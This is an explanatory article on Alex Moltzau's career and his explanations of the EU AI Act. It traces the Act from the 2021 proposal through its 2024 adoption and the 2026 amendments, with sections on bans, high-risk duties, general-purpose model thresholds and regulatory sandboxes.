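# Alex Moltzau's commentary on the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to adoption in 2024

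## Who Alex Moltzau is and how the AI Act was made

Alex Moltzau is a Norwegian AI policy specialist who worked at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to apply the EU's AI Act. He has explained the law to audiences in Norway and abroad. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, ranging from no specific duties to an outright ban. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Moltzau spent most of the time between those dates working in Norwegian research policy, outside the institutions that wrote the law.

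### Career

Moltzau's background is in social data science, not law. The OECD's profile page *Alex Moltzau* lists two master's degrees. The first is in social data science from the University of Copenhagen, with a thesis that mapped work on sustainable AI. The second is a European degree in artificial intelligence for public services, which four technical universities run together. The thesis for the second degree looked at how public bodies might use model cards, short documents that describe an AI model's purpose and performance.

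His main job in Norway was at the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium (NORA), a publicly owned group of 11 universities and university colleges and five research institutes. He coordinated its work on policy and ethics, and much of this involved mapping the country's AI laboratories and research projects, and then the AI projects inside the Norwegian government. He also sat on the committee that managed an agreement on AI between Norway and the United States Department of Energy. *Alex Moltzau*, an undated profile from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, credits him with a part in starting the "AI billion", which it calls the largest funding scheme for AI research in Norway's history. Such profiles usually rely on information from their subjects, so the credit is best read as Moltzau's own account of an effort that involved many people.

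None of the profiles gives a start date for Moltzau's job at NORA. The best evidence is his own account at a workshop of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference, held in Norway on 26 June 2025. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries* (2025), he said he had worked on AI policy nationally for five years, with the research community, and had then been in Brussels for one year. That means he moved around the middle of 2024 and began the Norwegian work around 2019, about two years before the Commission proposed the Act.

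Norway's digitalisation ministry lent Moltzau to the Commission in Brussels as a seconded national expert. According to *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*, a Centre for Science and Policy page for his visit to Cambridge in March 2025, he joined the AI Office "the day it went live". He worked in the unit for AI regulation and compliance (A2), within the Commission's department for digital policy. Some of his work was routine for a new office, such as recruitment and events. On the Act itself, he helped write implementing acts, the detailed rules by which the Commission puts an EU law into practice. He also worked on regulatory sandboxes (supervised programmes for developing and testing AI systems) and on the AI Pact, a scheme for voluntary early compliance.

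He must have returned to Norway after the June 2025 workshop, where he still spoke as a policy officer of the AI Office, but the date is not on record. He now works at the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir), where he is helping to set up a government AI unit called KI Norge (AI Norway) and concentrates on national computing capacity. The unit is meant to speed up the use of AI in companies and public bodies, Kragh (2026) reported in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*, when the unit's director, Hans Christian Holte, gave an interview about the job.

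Moltzau had argued for a unit of roughly this kind before one existed. In *Innspill fra Alex Moltzau til Digitaliseringsstrategien*, a submission to the government's digitalisation strategy, he recommended only that Norway immediately set up a national coordinating unit for AI in the public sector. He based part of his argument on his work with Digdir on an overview of public-sector AI projects, warning that the quality of such data falls quickly unless somebody maintains it. He also wanted the unit to stay out of enforcement, because he thought a body that helps projects should not also fine them.

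### From proposal to law

The EU makes this type of law in a fixed order. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then each work out a position. The law passes only if both approve the same text, which negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission try to agree on in closed meetings called trilogues.

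The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The proposal already took a risk-based approach. The Library of Congress's *European Union* (2021), a summary from that spring, describes a ban on some practices, mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and lighter rules for the rest. A public consultation ran until 6 August 2021. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. These dates come from Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, an entry on a Norwegian website about EU legislation, which reproduces the Norwegian government's memo on the Act.

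Trilogue began in the same month as Parliament's vote. Wikborg Rein (2023), a Norwegian law firm, listed meetings in June, July, September and October. After the 25 October session, its lawyers were still unsure whether the negotiators would resolve the contentious issues on schedule. The negotiators reached a deal six weeks later, on the night between 8 and 9 December. Wikborg Rein's *Update following the 9 December 2023 agreement on the AI Act* (2023) dates the deal to Friday 8 December, after 36 hours of talks, with a press conference the next day, while Europalov dates it to 9 December. Among other things, the deal set a definition of artificial intelligence that follows the one from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and excluded systems still under development from the law.

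Parliament formally approved the text on 13 March 2024, and the Council did so on 21 May. The regulation is dated 13 June, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, and entered into force on 1 August.

The Act's rules apply in stages after its entry into force. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, from 2 August 2025. Under the original timetable, most of the remaining rules were to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026), EU legislators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 to amend the Act and delay its high-risk rules. Moltzau's known explanations of the Act all predate that agreement, so they give the old deadlines for high-risk systems.

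### Moltzau's distance from the negotiations

Moltzau therefore joined the AI Office after the negotiators had finished. The "one year" he gave in June 2025 is a round figure, but even if he had rounded down from eighteen months, he would have moved in the last days of December 2023, two or three weeks after the trilogue deal. At most, he could have watched the formal votes from inside the Commission.

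None of Moltzau's published biographies mentions a part in the negotiations over the AI Act. They do mention the agreement with the US Department of Energy and a Nordic expert group whose policy paper went to the region's prime ministers. A role in making the EU's AI law would have been more impressive than either, so they would probably have included it. He could conceivably have had an earlier role from Norway, since he was already working on AI policy with Norwegian researchers when the Norwegian government sent the Commission a national position during the 2021 consultation, but no source connects him with that document. The omission from his biographies is fairly strong evidence that he had no part in the negotiations, though it cannot rule out informal advice.

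*Is Your Business Ready for EU's New AI Act?*, a seminar invitation from the Norwegian industry cluster GCE Ocean, introduced Moltzau as Norway's leading expert on the Act and as "directly involved in shaping the future of AI regulation". The quoted phrase fairly describes someone who drafts implementing acts, but a reader could easily take it to mean that he helped write the Act itself, which nothing supports.

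He did join people who knew the law's history. The European AI Office's *EU AI Act*, a slide deck with Moltzau's name on its last page, describes Spain's early preparations as the result of discussions "with A2, later AI Office, over several years". So the A2 unit was older than the office and had been dealing with member states about the Act well before Moltzau arrived. Anything he reported about the drafting would therefore be second-hand. His explanations are better evidence of how the AI Office presented the finished law, and of the implementing work he took part in, than of why the negotiators chose particular wording.

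### Why the Act matters in Norway

Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, under which it adopts EU laws that concern that market. The Norwegian government regards the AI Act as such a law and wants to adopt it quickly, so that Norwegian companies do not face different rules at home and in the countries where they sell.

The Commission did not mark its 2021 proposal as relevant to the EEA. The Council did so in its position of December 2022, and a Norwegian government working group reached the same view in autumn 2023. Norway must adopt the regulation unchanged, except for adaptations that the EEA's joint committee approves, and the Norwegian parliament must consent. In the government's initial assessment, provisions on criminal procedure and law enforcement fall outside the EEA agreement, so the Norwegian version may be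 somewhat narrower than the original.

The government sent a draft Norwegian AI law out for consultation on 30 June 2025, according to the law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *Norway's new AI Act*. *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, a March 2025 press release from the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, reports that the minister was aiming for a law in force from late summer 2026. According to the release, the Norwegian Communications Authority coordinates supervision, while KI Norge, which is part of Digdir, advises and encourages. This is close to the separation between helping and fining that Moltzau had asked for, although there is no evidence that the submission influenced it.

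### The record of Moltzau's own words

No Medium or LinkedIn post by Moltzau about the Act has been found, from 2021 to 2024 or later, so there is no commentary from him to set beside the individual steps of the lawmaking. His earliest dated talk on the Act was an online presentation, "Regulatory sandboxes: A view from Brussels", on 13 November 2024, more than three months after the Act entered into force. The only record found is a line in the programme of the University of Oulu's *HI Ethics Forum Webinar* (2024). He was also announced for two appearances on 22 May 2025, at a GCE Ocean seminar and on a panel at a data protection conference. CPDP's *Elevating AI Oversight* lists the panel's speakers and questions, but neither announcement includes anything he said about the law.

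Two fuller documents remain. The European AI Office slide deck is the only one that covers the Act as a whole, including its risk levels, timetable and supervisory bodies. Digdir hosts it, and the title page names Skate, a Norwegian forum of public agencies, as the audience. It is undated but probably from early 2025, because it lists the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices as a recent publication and has the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose models running until May 2025. The slides are in the office's name and consist largely of its standard material, so they are evidence of what Moltzau presented, not of personal opinions.

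The other is the transcript of the June 2025 workshop, where Moltzau spoke in the first person. His opening remarks, for which he allowed himself three minutes, dealt mainly with sandboxes. The transcript is rough (his surname appears once as "Mosul"), so it is safer to rely on the sense of a passage than on a single word.

The page for the March 2025 visit at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy lists six questions for discussion. One is whether general-purpose models would dominate the work of the Act's scientific panel in the coming years or leave room for narrower, high-risk uses that matter to member states. The questions suggest what interested Moltzau, but not how he would answer them. The page also mentions a 2024 article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* on why regulatory sandboxes should work with academia. The submission on the digitalisation strategy, the only text he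 wrote expressly as a private person, does not mention the AI Act.

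## Risk levels, bans and high-risk duties: the law and Moltzau's explanations

Moltzau's slide deck for Skate, presented in the name of the European AI Office, shows the AI Act's risk levels on one slide. The Act prohibits AI at the top level, "unacceptable risk", with social scoring and biometrics as the examples. High-risk AI, such as AI in employment or medical devices, must meet certain requirements. Chatbots that impersonate humans are subject to a duty of disclosure, and minimal-risk AI, such as spam filters and AI in video games, has no rules. A separate line on general-purpose models lists transparency and risk management for powerful models "that can be components of AI systems".

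The deck probably dates from April or May 2025, about a year after the Act's adoption. In *Norges KI-tilsyn* ("Norway's AI supervisor"), Eckhoff, a Norwegian official who apparently spoke at the same meeting, treated the Norwegian Communications Authority as already chosen to coordinate supervision. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance announced that choice on 26 March 2025.

Two other decks show which slides are the office's stock material. Wahal (2025), a colleague in Moltzau's unit, used nearly identical slides on the risk levels, the supervisory bodies and a planned help desk. Standards Norway's *Seminar AI and Standards* (2025), the slides from a seminar in Stavanger on 14 May 2025, has the same ten headings for the high-risk requirements and the same five links to the office's recent work. Moltzau's slides on sandboxes and Spain have no counterpart in Wahal's deck and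 are more likely to be his own choice, since sandboxes were his field.

Software that ranks job applicants is a good test of the one-slide version. Suppose a company sells a program that scores applicants from their CVs, and an employer uses the scores to decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

### The bans

The Commission's 2021 proposal had four bans. The adopted Act has eight.

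| Practice | 2021 proposal | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques meant to distort behaviour, if physical or psychological harm is likely | Also covers deceptive techniques, with or without intent, if significant harm is likely |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Ban covers age and disability | Also covers a person's social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | Ban covers public authorities | Ban covers everyone |
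| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Ban with exceptions | Ban with exceptions and stricter safeguards |
| Predicting crime by an individual solely from profiling or personality traits | No ban | Ban |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases | No ban | Ban |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | No ban | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons |
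| Using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation | No ban | Ban, with an exception for some police work |

The four new bans came from Parliament's position of June 2023. The trilogue narrowed some of them. For instance, Parliament had wanted to stop police and border guards from using emotion recognition, but the final ban covers only workplaces and education. Several of the Council's smaller changes from December 2022 stayed in the final law, including the extension of the social scoring ban to private companies.

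Parliament and the Council disagreed most sharply about live facial recognition. Parliament wanted to ban it in public places without exceptions, while the Council wanted police to keep it for serious cases. The Council largely won, so police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally authorise each use beforehand.

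European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, objected that the EU was legalising live facial recognition in public for the first time, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Fortune*. It also criticised exemptions for police, migration and security authorities that use high-risk AI. "Legalising" slightly overstates the change, because the Act lets each member state decide whether to pass a law permitting such use. But EDRi was right about the direction of the law, since a ban without exceptions had been possible and the Act instead sets conditions under which police can use the technology.

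The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the proposed bans were too narrow to prohibit much. The ban on manipulation required intent and physical or psychological harm to an individual, whereas online manipulation often causes harm gradually or across a group. The final wording addresses most of this. It drops the need for intent, covers harm to groups and, according to the Act's preamble, includes financial harm and harm that builds up over time. However, it adds a requirement that the harm be "significant".

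They also pointed out that the biometric ban restricted police use of live identification, but not its sale or its use by private companies. That gap remains. Data protection law and the Act's high-risk rules limit what a shop can do if it wants to scan its customers' faces.

None of the bans covers ordinary software for ranking applicants. A version that also analysed video interviews for signs of nervousness or enthusiasm would fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply to recruitment as well. The slide's one-word example, "biometrics", is too broad to show this, because it also includes unlocking a phone with a fingerprint, which the Act does not ban.

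### What counts as high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices, or its use can be listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Recruitment software was on the list from the start, and the adopted version mentions analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

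The 2021 proposal treated every system on the list as high-risk. The Council and Parliament both thought this would cover trivial tools, and each proposed an exception. The Council would have exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to object.

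The adopted Act, in Article 6(3), exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, and says when this can be so. The system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

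The seller of the ranking program could not rely on the last of these, even though a recruiter still chooses whom to interview, because under the same article a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, a term taken from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Scoring applicants on their CVs is clearly profiling, however carefully the recruiter reads the applications afterwards. A program that only finds duplicates among a large number of applications could qualify for the exemption, an example given in the Act's preamble.

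The provider makes this judgement itself, without the advance agreement from an authority that Parliament had wanted. It must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission later proposed dropping the registration duty, but the legislators put it back in their 2026 agreement, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. The duty matters because without an entry in the database, an authority would have little chance of learning that a company had exempted its own product.

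The slide's example of high-risk AI, "AI in employment", is therefore correct for the ranking program but too broad as a general rule. The list covers recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, the allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and the monitoring of workers. It does not cover an assistant that drafts a manager's emails, although that is also AI in employment.

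### The duties of provider and deployer

The requirements for high-risk systems changed less than the bans did. The basic set was already in the 2021 proposal, and the negotiators mostly adjusted the wording and moved some of the burden towards deployers. For the seller of the ranking program, the requirements look like this:

- **Risk management.** The seller must identify what could go wrong, such as the program marking down women who have taken parental leave, then reduce that risk and keep checking for as long as the product is in use.
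- **Data quality.** The data used to train and test the program must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Records of whom a company hired in the past may simply contain its old preferences.
- **Documentation.** The seller must describe how the program works and how well it performs, keep this file for ten years, and give employers usable instructions.
- **Logging.** The program must automatically record events, so that somebody can later trace how it behaved.
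- **Human oversight.** A recruiter must be able to understand the program's limits and disregard or reverse its ranking. The Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- **Accuracy and security.** The program must perform consistently at a level suited to its purpose and resist tampering, such as hidden text in a CV that is meant to raise its score.

The negotiators softened the data requirement, for example. The proposal required data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that no large collection of CVs could meet. The adopted Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". It also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Commission's later amendments would have relaxed that condition, but Digital Watch reported that the 2026 agreement restores it.

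Before selling the program, the provider must also set up a quality management system, check that the program complies with the Act, sign a declaration that it does, and attach the CE mark, which toys and electrical goods also carry. For hiring software, the provider does this check itself, without an outside body.

The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them. Before using a high-risk system on existing staff, it must inform them and their representatives. Applicants who are significantly affected by a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role in it.

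Parliament had wanted nearly every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* described this assessment as one of the novel measures companies would have to prepare for. But the adopted Act requires it mainly of public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with users of certain credit and insurance systems. For example, a municipality has to do the assessment before using software to rank applicants, but a supermarket chain can use the same software without one.

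Moltzau defended such duties with an example from product safety. Speaking in a personal capacity at a session of the Internet Governance Forum on 26 June 2025, he said that he did not find a car less innovative when he put his daughter's child seat in it. He argued that "well-applied" regulation leads to better innovation for citizens, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The comparison suits the design of the Act, which borrows heavily from product safety law, but it suits hiring software less well. There is no measure of a fair ranking of applicants as settled as the measure of injury that engineers use when they crash-test a child seat.

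The Act leaves much of the work of supplying such measures to technical standards. Its own requirements are general, such as "appropriate" accuracy, for which it gives no figure. Moltzau's deck lists ten subjects on which the Commission had requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, and gives August 2025 as the expected publication date. A provider that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. According to the Stavanger slides, the European bodies build on international standards as far as possible, provided these fit the Act's aims.

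Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had predicted this. They argued that the real rule-making would take place inside private standards bodies, where companies have the money and staff to take part, civil society groups mostly do not, and few people are experts on fundamental rights. They also noted that Parliament has no veto over the resulting standards. Their description is accurate, as is the deck's more positive description of the same arrangement, in which standards "play a key role for providers to facilitate compliance".

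The adopted Act partly answers the objection. It calls for balanced representation in standard-setting, and the Commission may write its own specifications if the standards are late or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. It also gives people a right to complain to a supervisory authority, which the proposal lacked. But the provider of the ranking program still checks its own work, largely against standards that no elected body wrote.

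### General-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It assessed systems by their purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose. The same model can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act as a law with product safety at its core, built to govern predictive systems by risk tier, and says the drafters added other provisions later.

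In December 2022, the Council proposed extending the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes, and left the details to an implementing act. ChatGPT had appeared a week earlier. By June 2023, Parliament had written separate duties for what it called foundation models. Late in the trilogue, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and preferred self-regulation, but the final deal kept binding duties in two tiers.

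All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also prepare technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, although open-source models are exempt from much of this. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, protect them against theft and attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

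This threshold measures the size of a training run, not the harm a particular use could do. For this kind of reason, Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for general-purpose models do not fit a truly risk-based approach. (An earlier version of the article acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology trade association whose members have an interest in lighter rules.) Two days after the deal was reached, Hacker (2023) called it extremely important in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, but criticised its treatment of general-purpose models and open-source software on different grounds.

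At the June 2025 session, Eltjo Poort, a vice president at the IT company CGI, said that rules based on a count of operations would be hard to maintain as the technology changed. Moltzau defended the threshold by comparing it to a speed limit, where additional requirements may apply above a certain point. He said the office was still working out the best way to do this and had not "figured out everything". The analogy explains why a law might use a simple number, but it does not fully answer Poort's objection that the number would go out of date. A speed limit does not need revising when engines improve, because the danger of a given speed stays much the same. But developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed number covers different models from one year to the next.

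The European Commission can change the threshold, and can also designate a model that falls below it. The Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for such a designation. Moltzau explained at the same session that the Act's scientific panel can also raise alerts about models that do not immediately meet the explicit criteria.

Both schemes can apply to the hiring program. If its seller builds it on another company's language model, the model's provider must give the seller information about the model, and the seller must meet the high-risk duties for the program. An employer might instead use a general chatbot to score CVs. The Act treats anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk as the provider of a high-risk system. The employer could then have to meet the full set of duties, including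 technical documentation for a system whose workings it has little means of knowing.

### The 2026 amendments

The agreement of May 2026 moves the main date for high-risk AI, including hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) traces the wider push for simplification to persistent concerns that EU rules discourage companies from adopting technology and slow down new products. The dates also moved because the standards that the deck expected in August 2025 were late, and companies would have had to comply without them.

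The agreement keeps the eight original bans, which already apply, and adds a ninth, on AI practices that generate non-consensual sexual or intimate content or child sexual abuse material. It also shortens a proposed grace period for the transparency measures on AI-generated content from six months to three, and sets a deadline of 2 December 2026. The agreement was provisional and needed formal approval from Parliament and the Council before it could change the law.

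For job applicants, the delay could last longer than the sixteen months between the old date and the new one. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A program that ranks applicants, bought by a private employer in 2027, could therefore stay outside the high-risk requirements as long as its provider does not significantly change the design.

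## Regulatory sandboxes and voluntary early compliance

According to the Centre for Science and Policy, Moltzau led the European AI Office's work on regulatory sandboxes and coordinated the group in which member states discuss them. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea of such supervised testing to British financial regulation in 2016.

### What happens in a sandbox

The Act outlines the rules for sandboxes and leaves the details to an implementing act. The European Commission published a draft of that act, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025. Under the draft, a start-up developing a program to rank job applicants could apply to join a sandbox, either alone or with an employer that wants to use the program. The program must not be on the market yet, unless the start-up is about to modify it substantially.

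The authority considers whether the company faces a real regulatory or practical difficulty, how much regulators could learn from the case, and whether the project serves the public interest. It also considers how innovative the system is and whether the proposal is mature and economically viable. It has three months to answer, and a rejected applicant can appeal. Small companies have priority and take part for free, although the authority can recover exceptional costs.

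The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. It sets the objectives, an end date and any necessary safeguards, and lists the requirements of the Act they will examine. For the ranking program, they might choose data quality and human oversight. Because the program processes personal data, the plan must also cover the data protection authority's role.

The start-up might first run the program on old applications and compare how it ranks men and women, then try it on real vacancies. Any testing on real applicants has to be part of the plan, and the Act requires the authority and the start-up to agree on safeguards for those applicants' rights. The authority gives guidance throughout and can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that the start-up cannot reduce.

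At the end, the company receives an exit report on the results and lessons and, if it asks, written proof of what it completed. Supervisors and outside assessors must count these documents in its favour. Under the draft, however, leaving a sandbox creates no presumption that the system complies with the Act, so the company must still carry out the full check before selling the program.

If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act. The same applies to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for them helped supervise the project and gave guidance. The company remains liable for damage to third parties, so an applicant whom the program unlawfully screened out during a test could still seek compensation.

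The protection from fines has limited value because the Act already exempts testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that tries its program only on old applications therefore faces little risk of a fine under the Act, and the protection mainly helps companies that test on real people.

### From an option to a duty

The 2021 proposal provided for sandboxes but let each member state decide whether to set one up. It kept companies liable for harm and gave them no protection from fines. The Council and Parliament both added that protection. The Council wanted to keep sandboxes optional, while Parliament wanted at least one in every member state. Parliament prevailed, and the adopted Act required each state to have a sandbox, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2026.

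The current deadline is 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The law firm Cooley reports that the deadline changed with the 2026 amendments, which became law on 27 July. The amendments also let the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

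The implementing act is further behind, and as of early December 2026 there is no sign that the Commission has adopted it. Comments on the Commission's draft closed on 13 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), was still commenting on a draft on 6 March, and Marcelin wrote in April that member states had to design their sandboxes without the act. The published draft could not be adopted unchanged because it gives the old deadline. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* also requires the implementing act to cover the governance of sandboxes, including the role of data protection authorities.

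The member states have agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields, as The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December. The principles are in a non-binding recommendation that the Commission proposed in September. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. These general sandboxes may suspend some legal requirements for a time, whereas those under the AI Act spare companies fines but mostly leave the requirements in place.

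### Moltzau's work and his case for sandboxes

Moltzau co-wrote the draft implementing act, according to his later profile at the Centre for Science and Policy. The profile does not specify his contributions, and many people work on a text of this kind, so no single provision can count as his opinion.

Moltzau made his own case for sandboxes at the June 2025 workshop, whose transcript Digital Watch published. He argued that responsible innovation needs evidence, that regulators are still learning about AI, and that a sandbox lets them learn while checking that a product works as intended. Otherwise, he said, people waste time and money on a "buzzword" or an unfulfilled promise. He announced that the draft would open for comment that autumn, though it came out in December, and encouraged listeners to respond because Europe did not necessarily have all the best solutions.

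He also mentioned the 2008 financial crisis, using collateralised debt obligations (securities built from bundles of loans) as his example of irresponsible innovation, and suggested that a sandbox could explore such risks. The example only partly supports his case, because those securities did much of their damage after spreading through the banking system, and a test of one company's product would probably not have revealed that danger.

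Moltzau's practical experience came from a Norwegian privacy sandbox that took only AI cases and published many exit reports. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) examines the Norwegian sandbox for lessons that could help in designing others in Europe. Its title reflects the conflict between helping and fining that Moltzau had raised in his submission on Norway's digitalisation strategy. Under the AI Act, the authorities that run sandboxes also enforce the law. The protection from fines eases this conflict during a project, but the same authority may later have to inspect the finished product.

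At the workshop, the researcher Thiago Moraes asked what role civil society and the people affected by AI should have before, during and after a sandbox. Moltzau replied that authorities should share exit reports widely so that others could learn from them. His answer addresses only what happens after a sandbox. Under the Act, an authority can publish an exit report only if the company agrees, and a company whose test went badly has a reason to refuse.

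The Centre for Science and Policy describes Moltzau's 2024 article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in one line as relating to the importance of working with academia within AI regulatory sandboxes, without giving his argument or evidence. The Act allows for academic participation, since it lists research laboratories and individual researchers among those whose involvement sandboxes should facilitate. The draft's article on participation refers to that list, but its own examples are testing facilities, innovation hubs, centres of excellence and "AI Factories", the EU's AI computing centres.

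Two of the six questions Moltzau took to Cambridge in March 2025 were about sandboxes. He asked how they could become more inclusive by learning from the "global majority", a term for people outside the West, without repeating a history of exploitation through technology. He also asked how sandboxes relate to other AI policies in different countries. One of the other four questions was how the AI Office deals with the environmental effects of AI when it prepares detailed rules under the Act.

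The other three, on scientific advice, covered the alerts that the Act's scientific panel can raise about systemic risk, how the panel balances general-purpose models and narrower high-risk uses, and how science and policy interact across the Commission's departments. Over two days he met, among others, a professor of EU law, a Microsoft researcher and several technology policy specialists.

The draft's rules on access reflect little of Moltzau's interest in learning from other regions. A company with no office or branch in the EU must pay a fee and appoint a representative who can be held liable. A small developer in Nairobi would therefore pay for a place that a similar company in Madrid would get free. European authorities could still learn from sandboxes elsewhere, and Moltzau had some contact with such work. The Datasphere Initiative (2025), which studies sandboxes around the world,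 thanks him for contributing in a personal capacity to its report on sandboxes for AI.

### Capacity, coordination and appeal to companies

The legal scholar Deirdre Ahern identifies three difficulties for the Act's sandboxes: whether authorities have the capacity to run them, whether authorities will coordinate, and whether companies will want to join. As Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, most experience with sandboxes comes from finance, while the AI Act covers a much wider range of risks. The same authority might have to assess both hiring software and medical devices.

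Capacity was low in August 2025, when Ahern found that only Spain had a sandbox in operation. According to Marcelin's summary, which accounts for 26 of the 27 states, five others were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not said what they would do. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and its AI authority used the experience to publish guidelines in December 2025. This partly supports Moltzau's argument about learning, because the guidelines can help companies that never took part, but 12 systems is a very small number for such a broad law.

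Coordination matters because the Act requires every member state to recognise the results of every other state's sandbox. This helps companies that want to sell across the EU, but it also means they lose little by choosing the most lenient authority. Marcelin raises this danger too. The harm is limited because completing a sandbox does not bring automatic approval, so another country's supervisor can still examine the product. Ahern does not want to centralise the sandboxes but argues for EU leadership, so that companies do not get conflicting answers to basic questions about compliance. The implementing act could provide some of this leadership, so its delay is harmful.

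The appeal to companies is harder to judge. Moltzau stressed at the workshop that small companies take part free of charge, but acknowledged that their overheads could still make it difficult. A start-up must still pay its engineers for the weeks they spend preparing documents for the authority. Natalie Cohen of the OECD was more doubtful. She said that some sandboxes had brought products to market, but mainly for larger companies, and that small ones may need funding, data or legal help.

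Marcelin reports studies suggesting that financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased investment in participating companies. This gives start-ups a reason to apply, but it is weaker evidence for Moltzau's broader claim, because investment does not measure whether products became safer or regulators wiser. Regulators may also have picked companies that investors would have backed anyway.

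The new timetable could also limit the benefit. A state that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, may take until early November to accept its first applicants. A company there would then have about a month to agree on a plan, test its program and use the results before the high-risk rules for hiring software apply on 2 December. The original timetable was even tighter, because the sandbox deadline and the start of these rules fell on the same day. Developers of AI for regulated products have until August 2028.

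### The AI Pact

The AI Pact, the other scheme Moltzau worked on, has a network that any organisation can join to exchange information about the Act, and a set of voluntary public pledges. The core pledges are to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to be high-risk, and teach staff about AI. Signatories can add others, such as labelling deepfakes. None of the pledges is legally binding.

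According to the Centre for Science and Policy, Moltzau "put together the AI Pact" with the Commissioner's team and helped launch it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Aleph Alpha. But the Commission had already called for interested organisations in November 2023, before he moved to Brussels. On an earlier page, the Centre credits him more specifically with gathering signatories for the commitments, which fits the dates better because the first companies signed in September 2024.

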